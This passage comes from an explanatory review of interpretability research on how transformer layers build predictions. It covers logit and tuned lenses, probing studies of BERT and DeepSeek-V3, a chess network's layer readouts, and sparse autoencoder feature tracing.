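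A lens can also pick up information that the model never uses. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" checks for this by finding the directions in the residual stream that most affect the tuned lens. It then sets each direction to its average value and measures how much the model's final output changes. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

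A further test on Pythia 160M replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens's readout and the model's final output changed in more similar ways at later layers than at early ones. An early readout is therefore a weaker guide to how the model will respond to a change.

### Does each layer reduce the error?

The lens studies measure predictions, while Jastrzębski and colleagues analyze the updates themselves. Their expansion of the loss implies that a layer with output F should change the loss by about F · g, where g is the gradient of the loss.

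We can check this in the toy example. Let "has" be the correct word and let the loss be -ln P(has). The gradient is the average of the unembedding columns, weighted by their current probabilities, minus the column for "has". After layer 1 this gives

g = (0.92, -0.73) - (1, 1) = (-0.08, -1.73)

The dot product with layer 2's update, (0, 2), is -3.46. The loss falls by only 2, from 2.17 to 0.17. The formula correctly predicts a drop but overestimates it because the update is large.

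The cosine between a layer's update F and the gradient g allows layers to be compared on a common scale. It is -1 when the update points directly opposite the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. In image classifiers, Jastrzębski and colleagues found consistently negative cosines, especially in the higher layers. Those layers mostly resolved borderline cases. Among images whose predicted class would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability, the next layer corrected a significant share, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

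Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far from chance for such long vectors. Each vector covered every position in a text and had about 8.4 million entries, and only 5% of random pairs of that length had a cosine below -0.0006.

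So the updates reduce the error on average, as the refinement account requires. But a cosine of magnitude 0.05 means that only 0.05^2, or 0.25%, of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. Even a perfect refiner would fall well short of a cosine of -1, because the gradient depends on the next word in the text, which is not in the model's input. The rest of the update may include features that improve the prediction only after later layers have used them, as the hierarchical account implies.

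### How much of the convergence is built in

Some convergence would occur even if the layers refined nothing. Suppose that 48 layers add vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, and that the starting vector is small enough to ignore. After k layers, the cosine between the stream and its final value is

sqrt(k / 48)

which is 0.5 after 12 layers, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36. The stream gets closer to its final value simply because it contains more and more of the same sum. The logit lens applies a fixed function to the stream, so its readouts would tend to approach the final output too.

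The tuned lens is trained to bring every layer's readout closer to the final output, so its accuracy would probably rise with depth in any network whose later layers hold more useful features. An image classifier that detects edges, then shapes, then objects would show the same pattern, because objects predict the label better than edges do. A smooth rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a transformer builds meaning from the bottom up or refines guesses across layers.

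In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to find the layer after which each place in GPT-2 XL's ranking of possible next tokens stopped changing. On 60,000 tokens of news text, the first place tended to settle first, then the second, and so on to the fifth. A simple classifier could also predict from the residual stream which place the model was about to settle, with 91% accuracy compared with 20% for chance.

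They interpret this as a series of separate tasks with sharp switches between them, and argue that it challenges the idea of gradual refinement. But when they tested the same network with random, untrained weights, its top words still tended to settle in order, up to the fourth. The classifier was still right 86% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. An untrained network has no useful guess to refine and has learned no tasks, so the order by itself supports neither view.

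One possible explanation is that the gaps between scores are widest at the top of the ranking. As the residual stream approaches its final value, the remaining updates become too small to reorder the top words, and only later too small to reorder the closely scored words below them.

Lioubashevski and colleagues also transplanted vectors between two positions with the same final prediction. In one example, the model predicted "artist" at both positions, but settled on it at layer 25 for one and layer 40 for the other. When they moved the vector from layer 25 into the slower run, it settled at layer 26. Vectors from just before the settling point almost never had this effect. They take this as evidence of a switch. But by their definition, the lens shows the final word at the settling layer and a different word at the layer before, so a sharp contrast is not surprising.

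Training affects what happens after the first choice has settled. When the trained model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% if only the last layer determined it. The late layers may improve the model's choice of alternatives, although the difference could also arise because choices settle sooner on easier texts.

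### A chess network that improves without converging

In chess, researchers can measure how good an intermediate prediction is, as well as how close it is to the final one. One version of the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, is a 15-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens and outputs a probability for every legal move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to this network and had the readouts from different depths play against one another.

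They rated each readout on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength:

| Readout | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| After 6 layers | 993 |
| After 12 layers | 1,117 |
| After 14 layers | 1,670 |
| Full network, 15 layers | 2,268 |

The readouts became stronger with every layer, but they did not steadily approach the final answer. The correlation between the intermediate and final rankings of moves stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only at the end. The probabilities stayed about as spread out from one layer to the next, so the network was reordering the moves rather than concentrating probability on fewer of them. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a queen move to a capture, then to a check and a rook move, all of which would have lost, before it became the correct knight sacrifice.

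Predictions can therefore improve across layers without converging. The refinement account requires early predictions to carry information about the final one, but in Leela the middle layers' rankings carried very little.

The late layers also made some predictions worse. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Earlier research had shown that Leela represents future moves, and in these puzzles too it represented and used the later moves of the correct line. In many of the puzzles, cutting a single attention link between the squares of the third and first moves made the correct move noticeably less probable.

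The network then replaced the solution with another move, mostly in the last feed-forward block. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted the prediction towards safer moves. Sandmann and colleagues changed the stream just before the last layer to reduce the weight the network put on limiting the opponent's threats. This recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network had built an answer by looking ahead and then revised it towards a general preference for safer play, so it appears to do some of what each account describes.

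This logit lens had no trained translators, so drift could have hidden some early agreement with the final ranking. But readouts that were mostly noise would hardly have reached ratings near 1,000. Leela also differs from a language model in important ways. Every square can attend to every other, and the network normalises the stream after each addition, so the plain residual sum doesn't apply. Still, the result shows that a transformer with residual connections doesn't have to converge smoothly, so the convergence in GPT-2 is somewhat more informative than the calculation with random updates suggests.

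### What the readouts keep and lose

A lens turns the stream into probabilities for words, which may not reflect everything the stream contains. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives this conversion. They showed three models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. They then trained simple classifiers to recover other facts about the image from the full stream, from the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the final scores alone.

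For Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes, the results included:

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy on the object's size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full stream at the best layer | 89% | 0.60 |
| "Yes" and "no" scores at every layer | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final "yes" and "no" scores only | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 50% | 2.00 |

The lens scores kept most of the information about the object in the question and lost more about the background. A classifier could recover size, although the questions rarely mentioned it and nobody would see it in a curve of "yes" probabilities.

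The final output also leaks this information. The researchers had used two lens scores per layer. With the same total number of scores from the final output, they recovered size equally well and the number of other objects slightly less well.

A classifier's success shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, the residual stream holds far more than a provisional "yes" or "no", so someone who used the lens to read the prediction at every layer could still miss most of what the model represents about the scene.

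On photographs, the predicted probability of "yes" also fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers before it settled. Fedzechkina and colleagues counted more switches between "yes" and "no" when they added noise to the image or when the object was less prominent. But they had trained their lenses on ordinary text, so some of the fluctuation may come from using those lenses on questions about images.

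## Do early layers guess common words?

In nostalgebraist's logit lens readouts of GPT-2, the earliest layers showed mostly nonsense. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses the tuned lens instead and describes a "guess-then-refine" pattern, in which early layers guess very common tokens and later layers replace most of them with tokens that fit the context. This is a strong version of the refinement account, but it holds only if the guesses come from the model rather than the lens.

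### The ten most common tokens

Gupta and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points, gave the models the text before the cut, and used the published tuned lenses for these models to read the top-ranked next token after every layer. They also counted how often each token occurs in Wikipedia and sorted the vocabulary into four groups:

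| Group | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 10 most common tokens | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All other tokens | 35–40% |

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but about a third of the final predictions. In Llama 3 8B, their share fell from about 57% to 30%. Tokens from the rarest group were the top prediction for only about 10% of the texts at early layers, and about four times as often at the end.

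Most of the early predictions changed in later layers. The final prediction was different almost 80% of the time when Pythia's first-layer readout ranked one of the ten most common tokens first, and nearly always when it ranked a token from the rarest group first.

These figures also show that the top prediction after layer 1 is a poor guide to where the model will finally predict a common token. Out of 100 texts, about 75 have a common token as the top prediction after layer 1, and about 15 of those keep it through the final layer. But about 33 texts have a common token as the final prediction, so in roughly 18 of them it replaced a different layer-1 prediction.

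Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of information. After one layer, attention has gathered little context, and the model has not yet reached the middle layers that recall most facts. The best strategy at that point is to guess common words, and they argue that training produces this strategy.

It is doubtful that early layers themselves guess common words because that is the best strategy under limited information. Training rewards a model for its final output, not for good guesses at early layers. The expansion of the loss by Jastrzębski and colleagues does imply some pressure on each layer to reduce the error, but a layer can do that without representing a sensible distribution over words. The argument applies more directly to the tuned lens, which is trained to predict as accurately as possible from each layer's vector.

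### Function words, facts and answer options

Gupta and colleagues also ran three case studies of how much depth different predictions need. In the first two, they took the model's final prediction and found the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked it first. Both models in this table have 32 layers, and the figures are approximate averages:

| Final prediction | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
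| Determiner, such as "the" | Layer 5 | Layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | Layer 20 | Layer 20 |
| One-token answer to a factual prompt | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

The first finding almost guarantees the difference between function words and content words. If the early readout is "the" for most texts, it will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the". The measure also counts the first time a token ranks first, even if the token later drops in rank.

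Gupta and colleagues recognised that word frequency could explain this result, so they tested factual recall to separate frequency from difficulty. They used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only those the model completed correctly. For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, for example, "City" is much easier to predict.

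However, the averages come from different numbers of prompts (409 for the first token, 846 for the second and 924 for the third), so some of the gap could reflect which facts are in each set. Gupta and colleagues also looked at wrong answers, using Google's Gemini 2.5 to decide where each mistaken fact ended. The later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than the first, but unlike with correct answers, longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers. They interpret the case studies as evidence that models use more layers for harder predictions. Experiments that remove layers test this claim more directly.

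The third case study used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including multiple-choice exam questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top of the ranking. The remaining layers reordered them. On the exam questions, Pythia's readouts favoured A in the middle layers and C and D later. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

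These ranks are averaged over many questions, so they may hide decisions on individual ones. If a model had correctly separated the positive texts from the negative ones by layer 20, and there were equally many of each, both words would have the same mean rank. But it is more interesting that the middle layers gather the answer options than that the early layers guess common words. The letters A to D rarely continue ordinary text, so the middle layers must have used the prompt to find what kind of answer is needed.

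### What a lens shows when the vector contains no context

The main objection to the common-word finding is that a tuned lens would show common words even if the early layers guessed nothing. Suppose that a layer's vector is the same for every text. The lens then has to give the same distribution, q, every time. Its training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final outputs, p_i, and q. If m is the average of all the final outputs, then

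average of KL(p_i || q) = average of KL(p_i || m) + KL(m || q)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals m, so the lens does best when it outputs the model's average word frequencies.

Consider three texts and a vocabulary of four words:

| Final output for | the | river | verdict | piano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Text 2 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
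| Text 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 30% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |

If the lens outputs the average, its mean KL divergence is 0.7 × log2(3), or 1.11 bits. Giving "the" only 10% and the other words 30% each raises this to 1.33 bits. Giving "the" 60% and splitting the rest equally raises it to 1.37 bits. So the lens learns to output the average, and "the" ranks first in every readout, although the model never ranks it first in its final output. An experimenter would find that 100% of the early predictions were the most common word and that later layers overturned all of them, even though the vector contained no guess.

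Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a real first-layer vector as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. A lens can use that identity to learn a separate average prediction for each current token, ranking "the" first after "of" and another word first after "the". This would probably account for the fifth of Pythia's common-word predictions that survive. The ten common tokens together make up a third of final predictions, so a lens that always showed the same word would be right less often unless that word accounted for most of that third.

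Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, tested how well a linear map can reproduce the predictions of a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. When they connected Pythia 1B's embedding directly to its unembedding, with no layers between them, the resulting surprisals had a correlation of 0.63 with the bigram model's. Inserting a fitted linear map between the two raised the correlation to 0.94. No layer had processed the vectors, so the improvement came from fitting the map. For the smaller Pythia 160M, the correlation was only 0.62 even with a fitted map.

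Chang and Bergen conclude that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe and find predictions the model never makes, while the logit lens is too weak and misses real ones. They think "intermediate prediction" is still poorly defined.

### Checks on the lens

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) relies on the tuned lens because training the lens on the model's own output adds no outside information. But that output also reflects average word frequencies, so a lens can learn them from the last layer and display them at the first.

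In one of several checks, Gupta and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many texts and found that the tuned lens's averages at early layers matched those of the final output. So the lens does not give common tokens too much probability overall. But the averages would also match if the objection were correct. In the example, the lens and the model both give "the" an average probability of 30%, and the difference appears only in which word each ranks first.

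They also point out that the lens is trained with the same objective at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only the early readouts. This is good evidence that early vectors contain less information about the next token than later ones. It does not show that the early layers guess, because the common tokens could come from the lens, which predicts average token frequencies only when the vector contains nothing more useful.

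For a more direct test, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B after reducing the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This is evidence against the worry that common tokens come first merely because they dominate the lens's training. But they didn't change the weights of the other nine tokens.

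The result is also hard to interpret. If the change simply multiplied the term for "the" in the KL divergence by 1/1,000, a fully trained lens would divide the odds of "the" by 1,000 at every layer, whatever the vector contained. In the three-text example, the probability of "the" would drop from 30% to about 0.04%. Since "the" stayed near the top, either the retrained lens was far from fully trained or the change worked differently, perhaps by skipping most of the cases where "the" was the answer. Skipping those cases would not answer the objection, because none of the three texts in the example has "the" as its top answer. All three would stay in the training data, and "the" would still come first.

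The logit lens doesn't independently support the claim that early layers guess common words. With that lens, common tokens were a minority of the early top predictions, and tokens from the rarest group dominated. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures at early layers, and note that the rarest group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly random readout would usually land there. The comparison does support their choice of lens, since the logit lens greatly underestimated the average probability of common tokens. But the common-word guess still appears with only one of the two lenses. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built from the average effect of a vector on later outputs, can't resolve this disagreement, because its readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were noisy and largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers.

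In the last check, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with a vector from another run to test the new vector's effect. They patched vectors from sentiment prompts into multiple-choice prompts. If a vector already carries the set of possible answers, the patched model should tend to produce "positive" or "negative" instead of a letter.

They had used the tuned lens to predict that this change would occur at the first layer whose top-ranked tokens were exactly the valid options. The prediction worked well for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted layer was too late, because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top of the sentiment readouts, and a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital in the multiple-choice ones. This is the strongest of the checks because it tests the model itself.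 It supports the claim that models gather the options before they choose, but it doesn't test whether the first layer guesses "the".

### Information that a model holds but does not use

The patching test matters because information that a lens can read may have no effect on the output. Barez and colleagues also warn that the tuned lens's learned corrections may hide intermediate steps by making them look like the final prediction.

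In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the other speaker's level from the residual stream at the position where the model was about to reply. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (25% for four levels) by layer 40.

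To find out where this information mattered, they took pairs of conversations that differed only in one speaker's expertise. They added the difference between the two internal vectors to one of the runs, and measured how far a classifier at the last layer moved towards the other conversation:

effect = (p_patched - p_original) / (p_other - p_original)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the other conversation's level. The measured effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. If p were 20% in the original run and 80% in the other, the layer 8 effect would move it from 20% to 20.6%, and the layer 36 effect would move it from 20% to 71.6%.

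A change made at a later layer has fewer layers in which to fade, so later changes would have larger effects in any model. But more than half the network comes after layer 36. The classifier at the last layer is also a weak measure, because partner expertise was hard to read at that depth. The outputs showed the same contrast, though. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

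In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite mismatch in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, vectors at the objects' positions affected the answer, although a classifier could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a classifier could easily read the count at those positions, but changing the vectors there had no effect.

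Another experiment by Chang and Bergen comes closest to testing whether models use the first-layer guess. They searched for a small set of parameters that reproduces bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a surprisal correlation of 0.96 with the bigram predictions, and the largest share of them was in the first layer's feed-forward block. When they removed such sets from otherwise intact models, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, made almost no difference.

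The first layer also moved the stream towards the form of the final prediction. In GPT-2 Large, a linear map from the stream to the final vectors needed a median rotation of 70.5 degrees before the first layer and 46.3 degrees after it. So the first layer's computation resembles predicting the next token from the current one, and the model depends on it. Chang and Bergen do not claim that models make bigram predictions along the way. Later layers may need these parameters because the parameters prepare features of the current token, even if those features are not a guess about the next one.

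Even if early layers do make bigram guesses, that would be only modest evidence for refinement. The hierarchical account also allows surface guesses before the model has computed the parts of an answer, and most of Pythia's first-layer guesses did not match its final prediction. The finding that models gather answer options fits refinement better, because this narrows the candidates to the right kind of answer and the patching results suggest that later layers use those candidates. But it also fits the hierarchical account if the model must work out what kind of answer the prompt requires before it can choose one.

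## Grammar before meaning and the order in which features appear

The best evidence for the hierarchical account comes from looking for the parts of an answer, rather than the early versions of it that researchers looked for in the lens experiments. This work began with networks that classify images.

### How an image network detects a dog's head

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, a classifier of photographs, and used the weights to work out how the network computes their responses. In an early layer, some neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a particular orientation. These neurons get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights from a simple curve detector with the same orientation are positive along the shape of the larger curve, so the neuron responds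 when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

Later layers combine such shapes into objects. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. For dogs, the network has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers, then merges them into neurons that respond to both.

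This is stronger evidence than the order in which features appear, because the weights show which earlier features a later one depends on. Olah and colleagues also rebuilt the curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, and the copies behaved much like the originals.

However, InceptionV1's design favours a hierarchy, because its neurons combine the outputs of the layer before and no residual stream carries earlier results forward unchanged. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in a residual network, but they call their evidence across networks anecdotal. The curve circuit also contains some refinement, since a rough curve detector feeds a better one with the same orientation. The left and right dog-head detectors inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them, much as WORK suppresses WORD in the 1981 reading model.

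### Probing BERT for a pipeline

Older language software analysed text in a fixed sequence of steps, usually called a pipeline. In the sentence "The report on the floods angered Maria because it blamed her", the steps would include:

| Task | Example of a correct label |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "report" is a noun |
| Constituents | "The report on the floods" is a noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "report" is the subject of "angered" |
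| Entities | "Maria" is a person |
| Semantic roles | "Maria" is the one who became angry |
| Coreference | "her" refers to Maria |

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether a transformer's layers follow the same order. BERT, a Google model, learned by filling in hidden words, so each position can use information from the words on both sides of it. The researchers left BERT unchanged and trained small classifiers, called edge probes, on these six tasks and two others about meaning. A probe receives only the vectors at the words it has to label, so it can link "report" to "angered" only if those two vectors already contain the relation.

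Their first measure lets a probe choose its own mixture of layers. For the word at position i, the probe's input is

γ × (s_0 h(0, i) + s_1 h(1, i) + ... + s_L h(L, i))

where γ is a scaling factor and the weights s_0 to s_L add up to one. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is then the average layer under these weights:

centre of gravity = sum over l from 0 to L of l × s_l

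The second measure uses a series of probes, where probe l can mix only layers 0 to l. The gain from a layer is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to it:

gain(l) = score of probe l - score of probe l-1

expected layer = (sum over l from 1 to L of l × gain(l)) / (sum over l from 1 to L of gain(l))

Suppose a model has three layers and the scores on one task are 60, 70, 78 and 80, starting from the embeddings. The gains are 10, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is (10 + 16 + 6) / 20 = 1.6. A task with scores of 60, 62, 70 and 80 has an expected layer of 2.4.

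In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same broad order: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and then coreference. Entities fit this order less neatly, since the probe could label many of them after layer 1 but needed many more layers for the rest.

The two measures differ on which layers contribute most. The gains were mostly largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow statistical cues are enough for many examples, while difficult ones need more layers. The embeddings alone gave the right part of speech for 89% of words. The expected layer is calculated without these words, so it describes only the words that needed context.

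Grammar was also easier to locate than meaning. On the two extra tasks, which concern the properties of participants in an event and the relation between two things, nearly every layer added to the gains. This gradual improvement looks more like refinement than a separate stage.

The 12-layer BERT showed the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth. The deeper model therefore seems to spread the same sequence over more layers, so each layer may do less of the processing. If parsing took a fixed number of steps, it should have finished at about the same layer number in both models.

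### When a later decision changes an earlier one

The order holds on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the 12-layer BERT at first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 they had identified it as the thing being "smoked", and over layers 3 to 7 the label changed from a place to an organisation, here a sports team. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as information about meaning correcting a lower-level decision.

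Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a television network. The probes first classified "today" as a common noun and a date. They switched to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and to organisation in layers 4 and 5. They began to label the network as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. The revisions roughly followed pipeline order.

Both examples resemble a reader's recovery from a garden-path sentence. They may also show later layers correcting what earlier ones wrote, which is the closest a transformer comes to top-down processing. But the researchers chose sentences in which the probes were unsure, and they didn't change the semantic role to see whether the entity label would change too. Each layer also has a separately trained probe, so some of the changes could come from the probes.

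### Would other test sentences give another order?

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the BERT result but disputed its interpretation. They measured each example's context length, the distance between the furthest words a probe has to consider. On several tasks, examples with longer contexts tended to need higher layers. A task can therefore seem to be handled in later layers because its test set contains many examples with long contexts.

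This can even reverse the order of two tasks. In the following invented example, the probe resolves dependencies earlier than entities at both lengths:

| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | 90% | 4.8 |
| Entities | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | 10% | 4.2 |

The averages put entities first only because most of the entity examples are short. Slobodkin and colleagues found that the same reversal was possible with the real tasks. When they gave both tasks the same mix of lengths, the gap between the tasks grew more than fiftyfold for one pair and shrank by 86% for another.

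Varying the lengths could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. That is a lot for a supposedly fixed pipeline, but the data still rule out about 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings. The seven tasks also left out parts of speech, the first step in the original order. The result weakens the claim that BERT handles grammar before meaning more than it weakens the hierarchical account. The hierarchical account could explain the effect of length if relations between distant words depend on more intermediate results.

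In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn concluded that the evidence for separate surface, grammar and meaning layers was inconclusive. With their own probe, which also took into account a token's position, the stage of training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities in those factors than in depth alone.

A probe may also learn a task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang checked for this by giving each word type a random label and training a probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels. In ELMo, an earlier language model, the first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than the second,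 but the second was much more selective. The layer that seems to represent grammar best can therefore depend on the measure.

The BERT study partly controls for what its probes learn on their own. Its expected-layer measure includes only improvements over the embeddings, from which a probe can already memorise each word's usual label. The probes at different depths also have similar numbers of parameters. But a higher layer may only make it easier for a probe to extract a property that an earlier layer had already computed.

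BERT also differs from the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are decoders and can use only the current and earlier words when processing each word. In "china today blacked out", a decoder's vector at "today" can't take account of "blacked out". Some researchers still prefer BERT for such questions. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) uses it partly because BERT's tasks separate grammar from meaning more cleanly than the open-ended tasks that suit decoders.

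### Grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested the order in which grammar and meaning appear in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

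The comparison at each layer tested whether sentences that were nearest neighbours on one side of the pairs had partners that were close together on the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sides are unrelated.

When the researchers joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end, pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and their score fell clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller decoders, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, behaved similarly, although in Gemma the paraphrase score rose earlier and then dipped.

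Grammar was present from the start and stayed, while similarity in meaning took many layers to appear. This fits the order found in BERT, but the measure of grammar is shallow. A sequence of parts of speech can largely be worked out from the words themselves, as the 89% figure for BERT suggests. Sentences with different structures can also share the same sequence. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last phrase describes the eating, while in "I liked the twist in the plot", it describes the twist. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 has parsed a sentence by its first layers.

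The researchers also tried to separate grammar from meaning. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same parts of speech to get a grammar direction S, and averaged translations into six languages to get a meaning direction. To remove the grammar direction from a sentence vector X, they computed

X - ((X · S) / |S|^2) S

If X is (3, 4) and S is (1, 0), for example, this leaves (0, 4). They then tested whether a classifier could still identify the sequence of parts of speech, and whether the correct paraphrase was among the three closest matches. These are the results at the best layer:

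| Direction removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's meaning | 85% | 66% |
| The sentence's grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's meaning | 85% | 83% |
| Another sentence's grammar | 81% | 85% |

Removing the grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find. This does not show that the hierarchical account is wrong to say meaning depends on grammar, because Acevedo and colleagues changed the vectors only after the model had computed them, and did not run later layers on the altered vectors. Removing grammar from a vector at layer 30 cannot undo any use that layers 1 to 29 made of it. A model could build meaning from grammar and then store the two separately.

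The result also differed on the neighbour measure, where removing the grammar direction clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, while removing the meaning direction hardly affected similarity in grammar. One would expect this asymmetry if meaning depends partly on structure, for instance on which noun comes before the verb. However, the sentences had at most ten words, and the two directions together accounted for at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers.

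### Following features from layer to layer

Probes can find only the properties researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a possible feature and interpret it by reading the texts that activate it.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features each to trace where features come from in Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model. For a feature in a layer's output, they searched for the most similar direction in the previous layer's output and in the outputs of the current layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. They then checked which of these matches were active on the same token:

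| Active match | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Previous layer only | The feature was carried over |
| Previous layer and a block | The layer processed an existing feature |
| A block only | The feature is probably new |
| None | The origin is unclear |

Many features in layers 0 to 5 had no clear origin. The pattern was fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From about layer 16 the share of carried-over features rose, and after layer 18 the share that came only from a feed-forward block fell. Gemma therefore seems to form fewer new features near the end, which fits the idea that early and middle layers build features and later ones mostly adjust them. Researchers have identified similar stages in experiments that remove layers.

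Laptev and colleagues also removed the matching earlier feature during a forward pass to see whether the later one disappeared. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one of the five closest at random, so similarity between feature directions is some evidence of a causal link. But removing a single earlier feature had less effect when the later feature depended on several.

Classifying features as new is less reliable, because each place in the model has its own dictionary, and a dictionary might miss a feature that the model already had. An apparently new feature could also be an old one whose direction has changed. A feature's label also doesn't establish how abstract the feature is. For instance, Laptev and colleagues list a layer 3 feature for terms related to gravity, which could represent a topic in physics or simply respond to a few words.

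### What it means for a feature to persist

Earlier work that Laptev and colleagues cite found that most features in the residual stream change little from layer to layer. In a strict hierarchy, each layer would replace simpler features with more abstract ones. A looser hierarchy would let the old features stay alongside the new ones.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features between layers by direction and compared the automatically written descriptions of what they represent. Descriptions of the most persistent pairs scored 0.682 for similarity in meaning, compared with 0.157 for the least persistent. Most of the highly persistent features represented a single token, usually a name such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott".

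A feature that records "Scott" resembles the trace of "plasma" that nostalgebraist found in GPT-2, which a later layer may need to copy. The "Scott" feature is neither a guess about the next word nor a new abstraction, so its persistence is poor evidence for refinement.

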